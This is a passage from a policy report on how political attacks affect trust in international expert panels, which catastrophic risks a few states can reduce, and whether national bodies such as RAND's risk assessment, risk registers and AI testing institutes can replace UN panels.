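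The survey asked about scientists of every kind, including historians and psychologists, and didn't mention international panels. Someone who trusts scientists at a local university may feel differently about a UN panel of several hundred experts.

### What praise and criticism do

*Elite Communication and the Popular Legitimacy of International Organizations*, by the political scientists Lisa Dellmuth and Jonas Tallberg, reports a January 2015 experiment with almost 10,000 people in Germany, Britain and the United States. Some people read a short statement that praised or criticised an international organisation, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated their confidence in the organisation from 0 to 10.

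The researchers randomly varied whether the statement came from national governments, civil society groups such as campaigners and watchdogs, or the organisation itself. They also varied whether it concerned the organisation's democratic procedures or its success in solving problems. They did this for the UN, the International Monetary Fund, the World Trade Organization and a regional body, either the European Union or the North American trade bloc NAFTA.

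Criticism lowered confidence by an average of 0.28 points on an 11-point scale, and praise raised it by 0.24. These effects are small, but they came from reading one short statement. Complaints about procedure lowered confidence about as much as complaints about results.

Governments and civil society groups were about equally persuasive overall, but when an organisation praised itself, confidence in it didn't measurably change. A panel that answers its critics with a press release about its own rigour will therefore probably achieve little, and would do better to find a respected outsider to defend it.

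Dellmuth and Tallberg conclude that criticism is more powerful than praise, but their figures support this only weakly. The difference between 0.28 and 0.24 is tiny. Their statistical test compares people who read criticism with people who read praise, and those groups would differ even if criticism and praise were equally powerful. Praise had the larger effect when the speaker was a government or a civil society group.

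They found that criticism from governments had no clear effect on confidence in the UN, although criticism from civil society groups did. Across all the organisations, government criticism had a clear effect only on people who identified with a governing party, and the effect was larger if they trusted their government. An American president who denounces a UN panel will therefore probably lower its standing among his own supporters and leave most other voters' views unchanged.

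The experiment was limited because people heard one side of the argument and answered straight away. Real voters hear both sides for years, and the effect of a single statement may fade within days. The experiment also took place before Donald Trump's first term, and Americans may since have formed firmer views of the UN. In *Legitimacy and Communication in Global Governance*, Dellmuth and Tallberg (2023) found no general decline in how citizens view international organisations, despite decades of criticism.

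### The effect of the leaked emails

The theft of climate scientists' emails in November 2009 allowed researchers to study the effects of a real scandal. *Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust* (Leiserowitz, Maibach and colleagues, 2013) compared national surveys of Americans from 2008 and 2010 and found that belief in climate change, concern about it and trust in scientists had all fallen significantly. About three in ten people in the later survey had heard of the emails, and roughly half of those, or well under a fifth of the public, said the story had lowered their trust in climate scientists.

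Most of the loss of trust in scientists was among political conservatives and people with a strongly individualistic outlook, who tend to dislike government interference in private life. Americans as a whole still trusted scientists more than other sources of information about global warming.

People aren't reliable judges of what changed their minds. Someone who never believed in global warming can tell a pollster that the emails lowered his trust in climate scientists, though he had little trust in them to begin with. The United States also went through a deep recession between the two surveys, which may have made the climate a lower priority for people.

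Stanford's Political Psychology Research Group, in *Trust in Scientists*, found that public trust in scientists who study the environment had not changed meaningfully after the leak and the discovery of errors in the IPCC's 2007 report. Another team, which reached a different result, asked about global warming instead, and this may explain part of the disagreement. It is uncertain whether the scandal lowered trust much nationwide. It more likely gave conservatives who were already doubtful a reason to distrust climate scientists more.

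### Does foreign pressure provoke defiance?

A panel's supporters often hope its findings will embarrass governments into acting. But a politician can present the findings as foreigners lecturing the nation, and voters may then rally behind their government. Political scientists call public criticism of another country "shaming" and disagree about when it works.

The political scientist Rochelle Terman, who has studied how shaming over human rights can fail, writes in Public Seminar that criticism between friends and allies is more credible and effective, whereas criticism of rivals often provokes defiance. Governments are much more willing to criticise their rivals, so shaming is most common where it is least likely to work. In a CISAC interview, *State shaming often ineffective*, she suggested that defiance arises mainly among the public and gives leaders a reason to resist, though she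 called this a hunch.

Tingley and Tomz, in *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance*, found much less defiance when the subject was climate change. In 2018 they asked 2,884 American adults to imagine that the United States had joined the Paris Agreement and promised to cut its carbon emissions by 25%. The researchers randomly varied what the government did next. Half the participants also read that many countries said the United States "should be ashamed of itself".

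| What the government did | Approval without foreign criticism | Approval with foreign criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Passed no new laws | 17% | 16% |
| Cut emissions by 5% | 64% | 42% |
| Cut emissions by 25%, as promised | 73% | 70% |

Foreign criticism mattered a great deal when the government had made only a small cut, but little when it had done nothing or had kept its promise, presumably because people had already made up their minds in those cases. Without criticism, the government would gain only nine points of approval by making the full cut instead of the small one. If other countries criticised it only when it fell short, the gain would be about 30 points.

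Republicans reacted in the same direction as Democrats, but less strongly. Their approval of the 5% cut fell by 15 points, compared with 24 among Democrats. However, Republican approval rose by five points when foreigners criticised a government that had kept its promise, which may reflect some defiance or just chance.

In follow-up experiments, the imaginary government answered its critics. An apology and a promise to do more reduced the loss of approval for the 5% cut from 22 points to 8. Telling other countries not to meddle in American affairs did little to restore approval. Criticism from allies was not significantly more effective than criticism from other countries, unlike in the research on human rights.

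Spektor, Mignozzetti and Fasolin (2022), in *Nationalist Backlash Against Foreign Climate Shaming*, ran experiments on nationally representative samples in Brazil and found that people strongly attached to the nation were more likely to reject foreign criticism of the country's climate record. According to Williamson's summary of the research, *How citizens' nationalist sentiments shape responses to foreign climate criticism*, it made little difference who the critics were or how they framed the message. But few strong nationalists wanted Brazil to leave international climate agreements, so politicians can't assume that voters who resent foreign criticism also want to withdraw.

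### People who would rather not read the criticism

In all these experiments, the researchers chose what people read. Outside an experiment, many voters never hear about a foreign minister's complaint or a panel's report, and those who look for such news may react differently from those who avoid it.

*Who Reads Criticism Matters* (Gruffydd-Jones, 2026) reports an experiment on 1,163 Chinese internet users in June 2021. Gruffydd-Jones asked them which of three articles they would like to read: one in which the United States condemned China's response to COVID-19, one about vaccines for foreign students, or one about monster films. He then randomly gave each person either the American criticism or the film article.

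About a third said they would choose to read the criticism, and they were less nationalistic than the rest. Reading it had almost no effect on them. The people who would have avoided it became more satisfied with the central government after reading it, by about three points, and with local government, by about five. They also became more likely to call China the best country in the world.

Respondents' opinion of how China had handled COVID-19 hardly changed, but they became five to six points more willing to support independent inquiries into it, including one by the UN. They apparently felt both prouder of their country and more curious about what had gone wrong. Their answers about satisfaction with the government, taken alone, would have suggested only a backlash. The sample was younger, more urban and better educated than China as a whole, and people in an authoritarian state may answer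 cautiously even in an anonymous survey.

Gruffydd-Jones points out that leaders who want a backlash have a reason to publicise foreign criticism to people who would otherwise ignore it. This may also apply to panels. The IPCC avoids singling out countries for blame, so its reports are probably less provoking than the statements in these experiments. But a politician can still present a general finding about coal as an insult to the nation's miners, and repeat it to people who would never have read the report.

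### Would a national body be more convincing?

Someone who dislikes the UN might reject a warning from a UN panel but accept the same warning from scientists in their own country. Researchers could test this by describing a danger, such as famine after a nuclear war, and randomly telling participants that the warning came from either a UN panel or their own country's academy of sciences. They would need to measure belief in the danger and support for action as well as trust in the messenger. Nobody appears to have published a test of this kind for a global catastrophic risk.

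Related experiments give conflicting hints about whether the messenger matters. In Dellmuth and Tallberg's study, organisations failed to raise confidence by praising themselves, which suggests that a UN panel might need national scientists to vouch for it. But those statements were about the organisations' own merits, and people may well doubt a body's opinion of itself while believing what it says about nuclear winter. In Brazil, committed nationalists rejected foreign criticism whatever its source, so a friendlier foreign messenger might not have helped. The researchers there didn't test whether a Brazilian messenger would have done better.

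A national academy also has opponents at home. American conservatives who distrusted climate scientists after 2009 distrusted American ones too. If the president appoints a national body's members, the other party may find it less credible than a UN panel. The advantage of a national messenger probably varies with the country, the subject and the party in power.

### Polls on leaving and on regulating AI

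Polls can indicate how many people share the aims of those who attack expert panels, but they can't isolate the effect of an attack. In January 2025, just before Trump returned to office, a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC found that about half of Americans opposed leaving the Paris Agreement and about a fifth favoured it, with many of the rest neutral. Slightly less than half of Republicans favoured leaving, so there was little support outside the party.

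The Pew Research Center surveyed people in 25 countries that spring, and in the median country about six in ten had a favourable opinion of the UN. In the same countries, a median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China, according to Pew's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025).

In the United States, a little over half of Republicans but only a little over a third of Democrats trusted their own country to regulate AI. Republicans are usually more suspicious of regulation, so the answers may partly reflect who was president. The question named governments and the EU, so we can't tell from it whether people would prefer a UN body. It was also about regulation, which the UN's AI panel doesn't do, so someone who wants Washington to write the rules could still welcome an international report on the dangers.

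### Why support for a panel and support for action differ

A political attack on a panel is most likely to lower confidence in it among people who support the attacking government, people with strong national pride and, in countries such as the United States, conservatives. Criticism from independent groups may also lower confidence among people who favour international cooperation, since such criticism lowered confidence in the UN. There is little evidence that attacks gain a panel new supporters, since people who didn't identify with a governing party showed no clear reaction to government criticism.

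People who lose trust in a panel may still care as much about the danger, because local floods, a family doctor or a national agency can convince them that it is real. They may also want their government to deal with it without the UN's help. In Tingley and Tomz's experiment, only about a quarter of Republicans approved of a government that did nothing about emissions, with or without foreign criticism.

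Trust in a panel doesn't guarantee much action either. Without foreign criticism, 64% of the Americans in that experiment approved of a government that had delivered a fifth of the cut it promised. Voters who accept a panel's warning may be satisfied with a policy far too small to remove the danger. A politician who wants to avoid stronger action may find it easier to offer them such a policy than to attack the panel.

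## Which catastrophic risks can a few states reduce without the rest?

A few states can greatly reduce a danger if they cause most of it, as with nuclear weapons, or if one of them can remove it for everyone, as with an asteroid. They can do less about greenhouse gases, and very little about disease outbreaks unless they pay for health systems abroad. Two states currently seem able to reduce the danger from advanced AI, but that may not last.

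Economists call protection from a worldwide danger a public good because everyone benefits from it, whether or not they contributed. Each government is therefore tempted to free ride, leaving the work to others. How much this matters depends on how states' efforts combine.

### Four ways that efforts combine

Economists used to assume that contributions to a public good add up. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) described two other types, in which everyone gets only as much protection as the smallest contribution provides, or as much as the largest does. Scott Barrett's 2007 book *Why Cooperate?* applied these types to global problems and added mutual restraint, in which states agree not to do something.

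In the table, x₁ to xₙ are the efforts of n states and X is the protection everyone gets. For mutual restraint, r₁ to rₖ are the chances that each of the k states able to do the harm will refrain, and R is the chance that all of them refrain.

| Type | Formula | Example | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of efforts | X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ | Cutting emissions | The large emitters, and preferably everyone |
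| Smallest effort | X = min(x₁, …, xₙ) | Detecting outbreaks | Every state |
| Largest effort | X = max(x₁, …, xₙ) | Deflecting an asteroid | One capable state |
| Mutual restraint | R = r₁ × r₂ × … × rₖ | Not using nuclear arms | Every state that has them |

The formula for mutual restraint is a simplification because it treats each state's decision as independent, whereas a nuclear attack would make retaliation more likely. But it explains why preventing nuclear war depends mainly on a small group of states. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and the others help by not building any.

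States should free ride most when protection depends only on the largest single effort, as with asteroid deflection, because a second, smaller mission adds nothing. They should do so least when the smallest effort sets the level of protection for everyone, because a state that does less also lowers its own protection. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, found this pattern in the laboratory. A rich country may still deflect an asteroid alone if the mission costs less than the damage the country would otherwise suffer.

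One risk can involve several types. In a pandemic, detection depends on the weakest health system, but a single good laboratory can develop a vaccine for the whole world. With AI, one company could discover and publish a reliable way to control advanced systems, but a single reckless company could still cause a disaster. A nationalist can fairly say that the leading country doesn't need the UN's help with vaccines or safety research, but that country does need others to report outbreaks and restrain their own AI companies.

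### A deal between the United States and China

Suppose a group of states accounts for a share s of a dangerous activity and cuts its own part by a fraction c. Some of the activity will move to other countries, so let l be the fraction of the cut that reappears elsewhere. The world total then falls by:

s × c × (1 − l)

The United States and China have 90% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, according to the United Nations report on AI. If they halved their part (c = 0.5) and a fifth of the cut moved abroad (l = 0.2), the total would fall by 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 36%.

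The same deal on greenhouse gases would achieve less than half as much. China produced 29.5% of the world's emissions in 2025 and the United States 11.1%, according to EU data in Argus Media's *Global GHG emissions reached fresh high in 2025* (2026). Together they produced 40.6%, so the deal would cut world emissions by about 16%. The result changes little with the slightly different 2024 shares in Rhodium Group's *Global Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (2025), or with the newer estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* of where the world's AI computing power has gone since 2022.

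| Activity | United States | China | Fall in world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI computing power, UN panel | 75% | 15% | 36% |
| AI computing power, Epoch AI | 72% | about 10% | 33% |
| Greenhouse gases in 2025, EU data | 11.1% | 29.5% | 16% |
| Greenhouse gases in 2024, Rhodium Group | 12% | 26% | 15% |

If India, the EU, Russia and Indonesia joined the climate deal, it would cover 62% of emissions and reduce the total by about 25%, still a smaller cut than two countries could make in computing power. The computing deal would become as weak as the two-country climate deal only if nearly two-thirds of the computing power it cut moved to countries outside the deal.

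One of the comparison's two large gaps is that it leaves out growth. AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). At that rate, the world would make up a 36% cut in under five months, so a useful deal would have to limit the growth of computing capacity as well as its size.

The other is that a 36% fall in computing power doesn't mean a 36% fall in danger. Most of this computing power could run harmless services while one cluster trained a model that nobody could control. Loss of control is therefore closer to mutual restraint, and the number of states able to train such a model, which is small, matters more than total computing power. According to the United Nations report, American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35, and the rest of the world 13.

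### When every state has to succeed

Suppose instead that a dangerous virus appears in each of 190 states, and that each state independently has a 99% chance of containing it. The chance that all of them succeed is 0.99^190, or about 15%. Even with very competent governments, the virus would therefore escape from at least one state about 85% of the time.

The chance of complete success falls as the number of states rises, because each state is another opportunity for failure. It is therefore even lower than the 0.99 given by the formula for the smallest effort, which sets protection at the level of the weakest state.

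A small group of states can't do much about this by improving only its own defences. If ten rich states became perfect at containment and the other 180 stayed at 99%, the chance that all 190 succeed would rise only from 15% to 16%. If all 190 reached 99.9%, it would rise to 83%. A few rich states could still pay for much of that improvement, but they would have to spend the money in other countries, with those countries' permission.

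The assumptions behind the 15% figure are pessimistic, because a new virus rarely appears everywhere at once, and a country that fails to contain an outbreak can still warn others in time for them to prepare. Failures also tend to cluster, because neighbouring countries share weak clinics and porous borders. Clustering raises the chance that all the states succeed above 15%, but it also means that more of them may fail at once.

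### Experiments with a catastrophic threshold

Some dangers increase gradually, while others may have a threshold beyond which disaster follows, such as the amount of warming that would make an ice sheet collapse. A known threshold changes the incentives, because an effort that falls just short of avoiding it is wasted. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested whether people respond to these incentives as theory predicts.

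Researchers recruited 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany and put them in groups of ten. To prevent a disaster, a group had to contribute 150 poker chips. Each student had €11 to spend on up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten at €1 each. Each also had €20 that they couldn't spend on chips. Every chip contributed paid each member of the group €0.05. If the group fell short, each member lost €15.

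Each student finished with €32.50 if everyone gave 15 chips and €16 if nobody gave any. Before contributing, the students proposed a group target and pledged individual contributions, but neither was binding.

In some groups, the students didn't know exactly how much they would lose. In others, they didn't know the threshold, which a computerised spinning wheel set between 100 and 200 after they had contributed.

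| Threshold | Loss per student | Groups that avoided disaster | Average chips per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 8 of 10 | 151 |
| 150 | €10 to €20 | 10 of 10 | 156 |
| 100 to 200 | €15 | 0 of 10 | 77 |
| 100 to 200 | €10 to €20 | 0 of 10 | 80 |

Uncertainty about the threshold ruined cooperation, though uncertainty about the size of the loss did not harm it. Of the 20 groups with an uncertain threshold, 16 gave too little to have any chance of avoiding the loss. The other four had at most a 20% chance, and all of them failed. When the threshold was known, 98% of students gave at least what they had pledged. In each of the two known-threshold groups that failed, one student gave far less than they had pledged.

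Uncertainty about the threshold gives each student a reason to hold back chips. Suppose everyone plans to give 20 chips, enough to avoid disaster wherever the threshold turns out to be. A student who holds back one expensive chip saves €1, loses the €0.05 it would have paid, and raises the risk of disaster by one percentage point, which costs €0.15 on average. The student therefore gains €0.80, and everyone else has the same incentive. When the threshold is known to be 150 and the group is giving exactly that, holding back one chip causes the disaster and costs the student €15.

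By the same arithmetic, cooperation should hold only if the possible thresholds span no more than 15.8 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested ranges narrower and wider than that. When the threshold was between 145 and 155, four groups made themselves completely safe and the other six had at least a 30% chance of being safe. All ten groups failed when it was between 140 and 160, and all ten failed when it was between 135 and 165.

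The second paper reports the same results as the first for the fixed threshold and the widest range, so it apparently reuses the first paper's groups for those two conditions. The evidence for a sharp limit therefore comes mainly from 30 new groups of students at one university.

### The value of a shared estimate

These results are the best experimental argument for a scientific panel. If states agree on where the danger begins, each can work out its share of the effort and see that the others also have a selfish reason to do theirs. Barrett writes in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that in this case "nature herself enforces an agreement". The students found the fair share easily, and more than half of those facing a fixed threshold and a fixed loss gave exactly 15 chips.

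Everyone also has to work from the same estimate. If half of a group were told that the threshold is 120 and the other half that it is 180, the first half would think 12 chips each was enough, while the second half would expect failure and might give nothing. The experiments didn't test this, because everyone received the same information, but separate national panels could easily give governments different estimates.

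Barrett and Dannenberg suggest that climate negotiators wanted scientists to set the limit on warming because a limit set by politicians wouldn't be credible.

The results also suggest that a panel might do more for cooperation by better estimating how many burning cities would cause a famine than by working out a more exact death toll from nuclear war. Even a much better estimate might not help, as when narrowing the range from 100 chips to 30 made no difference. But a rough warning can still be useful. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reviews earlier experiments and reports that people cooperate more when a threshold is uncertain than when there is none.

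A deal on computing power needs the United States and China to agree about the danger, but it could survive even if most other governments doubted the estimate, whereas outbreak control needs almost every state. A panel open to every state is therefore most valuable for sum and weakest-link dangers, while two rivals could in principle commission a joint study of a danger that only they create.

A shared estimate can also weaken cooperation. If a northern country learned that its harvests would improve for decades, it would have less reason to cut emissions. A finding that the threshold was far away would encourage all countries to relax their efforts.

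Real negotiations differ from the experiment in other ways. The students were equally rich and equally exposed, and they risked €15 that was not their own. Hurlstone, a psychologist who reviewed such experiments, writes that cooperation depends partly on differences in wealth, responsibility and exposure, and on the tendency to care less about future generations. States that will meet again next year also care about their reputations, which might make them more reliable than anonymous students.

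The biggest problem is that the real threshold may never be clear enough. Barrett told Climate Central that scientists can't reduce the uncertainty about catastrophic climate change to nearly zero. For AI, they haven't even agreed on a unit for measuring a threshold. A panel that pretended to know more than it did might get governments to cooperate for a while, but they would have good reason to ignore it once they found out.

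Barrett and Dannenberg therefore recommend other ways to make cooperation in countries' interest, such as the ozone treaty's restrictions on trade with countries that stayed out. A small group of states can use this method if it controls a market that others need.

### Where the theory is weak

The calculations use a fixed share for each country, but shares can change quickly. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, found the same split between the two countries as the UN panel. In their data, China's share rose from about 20% to 40% and then fell to 15% within about six years. They estimate that their data cover only 10–20% of the world's capacity, and warn that national shares may change dramatically. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls the American lead "fragile" because power shortages and local opposition are slowing construction in the United States while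 Gulf states offer developers energy and money.

If the United States and China froze their computing power while the rest of the world's kept growing 3.3-fold a year, the other countries would overtake them in less than two years, but they would need chips to do it. According to the United Nations report, one company holds at least 80% of the market at each of several steps in chip production. These companies include one in Europe that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines and one in East Asia that makes the chips. A group of states that included these companies' home governments could considerably slow the spread of computing power.

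Computing power can also be counted by owner rather than by location. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies own just over 5% of the computing power of leading AI chips, not counting smuggled chips. Companies can also rent computers in other countries, so cutting computing power in one country may not restrain the people who use it.

AI may also need less hardware in future. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matched xAI's Grok 4 on several tests with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone with suitable computers can run it and remove its safeguards. A deal between two states might delay the most powerful systems without stopping weaker but still dangerous ones from spreading.

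Finally, rivals may not believe each other's science. The students in Magdeburg watched the wheel set the threshold, so nobody could accuse anyone else of inventing it. An American official who reads a Chinese estimate of AI risk may suspect that it is meant to slow American companies, and a Chinese official may suspect that an American estimate is meant to slow Chinese ones. Experts from third countries could help, but both governments would have to let them see the evidence.

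The two governments would also have to trust each other's figures for how much computing power they own. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought China chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s through 2025. With a range that wide, an American inspector would struggle to tell whether China had halved its computing power.

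## Can national institutions do the work of an international panel?

National institutions can do some things that no international panel can, such as testing an AI model before its release or planning how to feed a city after a disaster. But they have a harder time convincing other governments, and a hostile government can shut down its own expert institutions more easily than it can shut down a UN panel.

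### The case for national bodies

A national framework is the set of laws, agencies and assessments that a state uses to study and reduce a catastrophic risk. A parliament can order an agency to report by a certain date and summon the minister if it misses the deadline. The agency can read intelligence that no government would show to a UN panel with Russian, Chinese and American members. Taxes fund its work, whereas the IPCC has to ask governments for donations. Voters who think the UN serves foreigners may also be more willing to listen to scientists from their own country, though this is a guess.

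People can prefer national bodies without doubting the dangers. Carson and Rogers, two former members of Congress from opposite parties, argued on the news site Breaking Defense that the federal government should plan for another pandemic and other poorly understood threats. Writing as former national security officials, they urged Congress to pass a law that did not depend on the UN.

### The American law of 2022

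Congress passed that law, the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, in December 2022. Its text, in the U.S. Code's *Domestic Security* title, sets out four steps:

1. The homeland security secretary and the head of FEMA, the federal disaster agency, assess the risks with officials from across the government. They report to Congress within a year, and then every ten years.
2. They add a strategy to each federal emergency plan for meeting civilians' basic needs after a catastrophe.
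3. Within a year of that, FEMA runs an exercise to test the strategy.
4. Within another year, the secretary tells Congress how the exercise went.

The planners must assume that power, water and communications have failed, that state governments can barely function, and that the armed forces are too busy to help. These assumptions are useful because ordinary disaster plans rely on help from outside the affected area.

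The law sets no deadline for the second step, and the later deadlines are counted from it, so an administration can postpone everything after the first report. According to the U.S. Code, the secretary gets no new authority except to coordinate the assessments. An earlier bill, described in *Senate Report 117-254*, would have created a committee of agencies to judge whether the plans for keeping the government running were good enough, but the final law left it out.

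The homeland security department assigned the first assessment to RAND, an American research institute. The resulting report, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), covered six dangers.

| Danger | Likelihood | Risk over the next decade |
|---|---|---|
| Supervolcano | One supereruption in about 15,000 years | Steady or falling |
| Asteroid about 3 km wide | One impact in about 10 million years | Steady or falling |
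| Nuclear war | Estimates from negligible to over 80% this century | Rising |
| Warming above 4°C | Under 1% | Rising |
| Severe pandemic | No single figure | Rising |
| AI catastrophe | Deeply uncertain | Apparently rising, by an unknown amount |

Some of these figures could help a budget office. Over 30 years, they imply a chance of about 0.2% for a supereruption and 0.0003% for a large asteroid impact, which makes the eruption nearly 700 times as likely. NASA pays for much of the world's search for asteroids, whereas Willis and colleagues call the monitoring of supervolcanoes inadequate. But money can do more about asteroids, because nobody knows a credible way to prevent an eruption.

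The range for nuclear war is too wide to be useful. Congress had asked for expert estimates of the combined risk over 30 years, but the main findings don't include any. The assessment explains why it doesn't focus on probabilities, and the explanation has some merit, because the chance of nuclear war depends on decisions that leaders haven't yet made.

The national assessment also relied only on unclassified literature, so it did not draw on the government's secret information. Much of its climate chapter comes from the IPCC, and its probabilities for different amounts of warming from the UN Environment Programme, so it depended on the international assessments it might be expected to replace.

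Preston (2024), who co-wrote the climate chapter, argued in *IPCC's Next Assessment Needs to Tackle the Complexities of Catastrophic Risk* that the IPCC should fill the gap in knowledge about the most severe climate risks. He and his RAND colleagues had found no agreed definition of when climate change becomes a global catastrophe. They concluded that a global catastrophe was unlikely by 2050, though many smaller disasters could add up to one later.

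Roger Pielke Jr., whom the AfD quotes against the IPCC, called the assessment "well done" on a page hosted by AEI, an American think tank. He stressed that it doesn't list climate change as an existential risk, meaning a threat of human extinction. The RAND researchers point out that the IPCC hasn't called it one either. Some people may accept a finding more readily from RAND than from the IPCC, even when RAND took it from the IPCC.

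FEMA doesn't appear to have published the required strategy or held the exercise. In March 2025 Trump ordered his national security adviser to coordinate a National Risk Register of threats to infrastructure within 240 days, but no public version seems to exist. Willis and colleagues also recommended more international dialogue on these risks, but the administration has since withdrawn from the IPCC and the WHO.

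### Risk registers in Britain and Switzerland

Since 2008, Britain has published a National Risk Register based on a secret assessment that ministers use. For each of nearly 90 risks in the 2025 edition, officials describe a reasonable worst case, then score its likelihood and impact. They put the chance of a pandemic within five years at 5% to 25%. Slower dangers, including climate change and the wider effects of AI, go into a separate Chronic Risks Analysis.

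Britain's National Risk Register failed to anticipate the scale of COVID-19. In the 2017 edition, officials estimated that a flu pandemic could kill up to 750,000 people, but that a new infectious disease might kill up to 100. COVID-19 killed more than 200,000 people in Britain. In 2024 the public inquiry led by Heather Hallett, a former judge, found that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic, and that a small group of officials and advisers had settled on one scenario with too few outsiders to challenge it. Still, because the government had published the register rather than keeping it secret, anyone could compare the forecast with what happened.

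Switzerland, with about nine million people, has a similar system. Its civil protection office examined 44 dangers in 2020 and ranked a long winter electricity shortage first, ahead of a flu pandemic and a mobile network failure. The country also has enough fallout shelter places for its whole population because of building rules that date from the 1960s. Switzerland could do all this without a treaty or the approval of other governments.

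But shelters don't help much against famine. Switzerland imports roughly half its food, so it needs to know how much a nuclear war would reduce harvests in the countries that supply it. Swiss universities have excellent climate scientists who could study this, but most countries of Switzerland's size have neither the scientists nor the shelters.

### The American study of nuclear war

The United States has produced its own counterpart to the UN study of nuclear war, the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). Congress authorised it in 2021, three years before the UN vote, and asked how nuclear wars ranging from a small regional exchange to a large war between major powers would affect the atmosphere, according to Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*. The request did not cover fallout.

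A committee of scientists reviewed the published research and set out four scenarios, from a single explosion to much larger exchanges. It traced the effects from burning cities to rising smoke, changes in climate, and damage to ecosystems and economies. At every step it found gaps in the data that limit predictions. It recommended that American agencies support research groups in running their models on the same cases to find out why their results differ.

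So the study doesn't settle whether a war between India and Pakistan would put enough soot high in the air to cause a worldwide famine. The proposed comparisons might help settle it, if the agencies pay for them. They would show whether the Los Alamos group and its critics disagree about how cities burn or about what happens to the smoke afterwards.

The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American nuclear weapons, funded the National Academies study. At the launch, the organisers said that researchers should concentrate less on extreme cases and more on the "realm of possible outcomes", according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*. This is sensible advice for a field that had relied on a few dramatic scenarios, but a foreign reader might reasonably ask whether a weapons agency would welcome an extreme result. A British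 official might likewise ask whether opponents of nuclear weapons on the UN panel would welcome a mild one. Neither suspicion is evidence of bias, and if the two studies agreed, the result would be unusually convincing because their sponsors want different things.

Leaving radioactive fallout out of a study matters most to countries downwind of a war. The UN panel covers fallout, and a national study could too, but Congress had no strong reason to ask for that.

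### Who tests AI models?

National bodies have the clearest advantage in testing AI. Unlike the UN's AI panel, government engineers can test unreleased models.

In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, does this work. It made testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute, and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to their most advanced models before release. Officials decide which models qualify through a classified process.

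Tanner and colleagues note that the order gives no purpose for the 30 days beyond deciding whether a model belongs on the list, and doesn't directly mention testing. It puts the Treasury and two security agencies in charge and gives CAISI's parent agency only a consulting role. It is unclear whether CAISI's testers will get to use the access.

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding", which means that nobody can enforce it in court.

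Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, also depends on the companies' consent. It publishes research and reports on trends in what the most advanced models can do. Since 2024 it has made its testing software, Inspect, available for free, so other governments can run the same kinds of tests on any model they can access.

| Arrangement | Access to unreleased models | Power to compel companies | What other states can use |
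|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Agreements with five companies | None | The evaluations it chooses to publish |
| June 2026 order | Up to 30 days, if the developer agrees | None | Nothing from the classified process |
| White House accord | Through auditors, on terms still unclear | None | Unclear |
| UK AI Security Institute | By agreement | None | Research, trend reports and free software |

Neither government has passed a law making access compulsory, although the power to legislate is supposed to be a state's great advantage over a panel. They may have good reasons, since companies probably share more when they cooperate willingly than when the law compels them. But voluntary access also allows a developer to withdraw when its results are most worrying.

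A good testing centre in one country is useful to its allies only while relations stay friendly, and other governments can't count on the United States to share models or findings. After Washington held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 model in 2026, many governments in an American-led technology partnership wanted reassurance that they would keep their access, according to participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised.

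### Political interference at home

Nationalists often complain that politics has corrupted international panels. American climate science shows that a national body can be more exposed.

A 1990 law requires the US government to assess the effects of climate change on the country at least every four years. Hundreds of scientists write this National Climate Assessment, most of them unpaid. On 28 April 2025 the Trump administration dismissed the nearly 400 people working on the sixth edition, saying that it was reconsidering the report's scope. Two months later the website with the earlier editions went offline, though copies survive elsewhere. Two American scientific societies offered to publish some of the research, but their publications can't replace a report that federal agencies must produce by law.

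The same administration could walk away from the IPCC, but it couldn't dismiss the panel's authors.

In July 2025 the Energy Department published a climate report by five authors whom the energy secretary, Chris Wright, had chosen. All five were known for doubting mainstream views on the severity of climate change. They argued that carbon dioxide probably does less economic damage than most people believe, and that aggressive emission cuts could do more harm than good. Wright said he had "exerted no control over their conclusions", but his choice of authors had made such conclusions likely.

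More than 85 climate scientists, organised by Andrew Dessler and Robert Kopp, answered with a review of over 400 pages. They accused the five of selecting evidence and misrepresenting other people's research. Benjamin Santer, whose chapter had caused the IPCC's 1995 dispute, said the five had misrepresented his work too. The National Academies funded a separate review themselves that September, and concluded that the evidence of harm from greenhouse gases was beyond scientific dispute.

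Two campaign groups also sued. American law requires federal advisory committees to have balanced membership and, in general, open meetings, but Wright's group had worked in private. Wright disbanded it in September, and in January 2026 a federal judge in Boston ruled that the department had broken the law. The Environmental Protection Agency had cited the group's report when it proposed to repeal its finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public. The agency completed the repeal in February 2026 but relied mainly on legal arguments instead.

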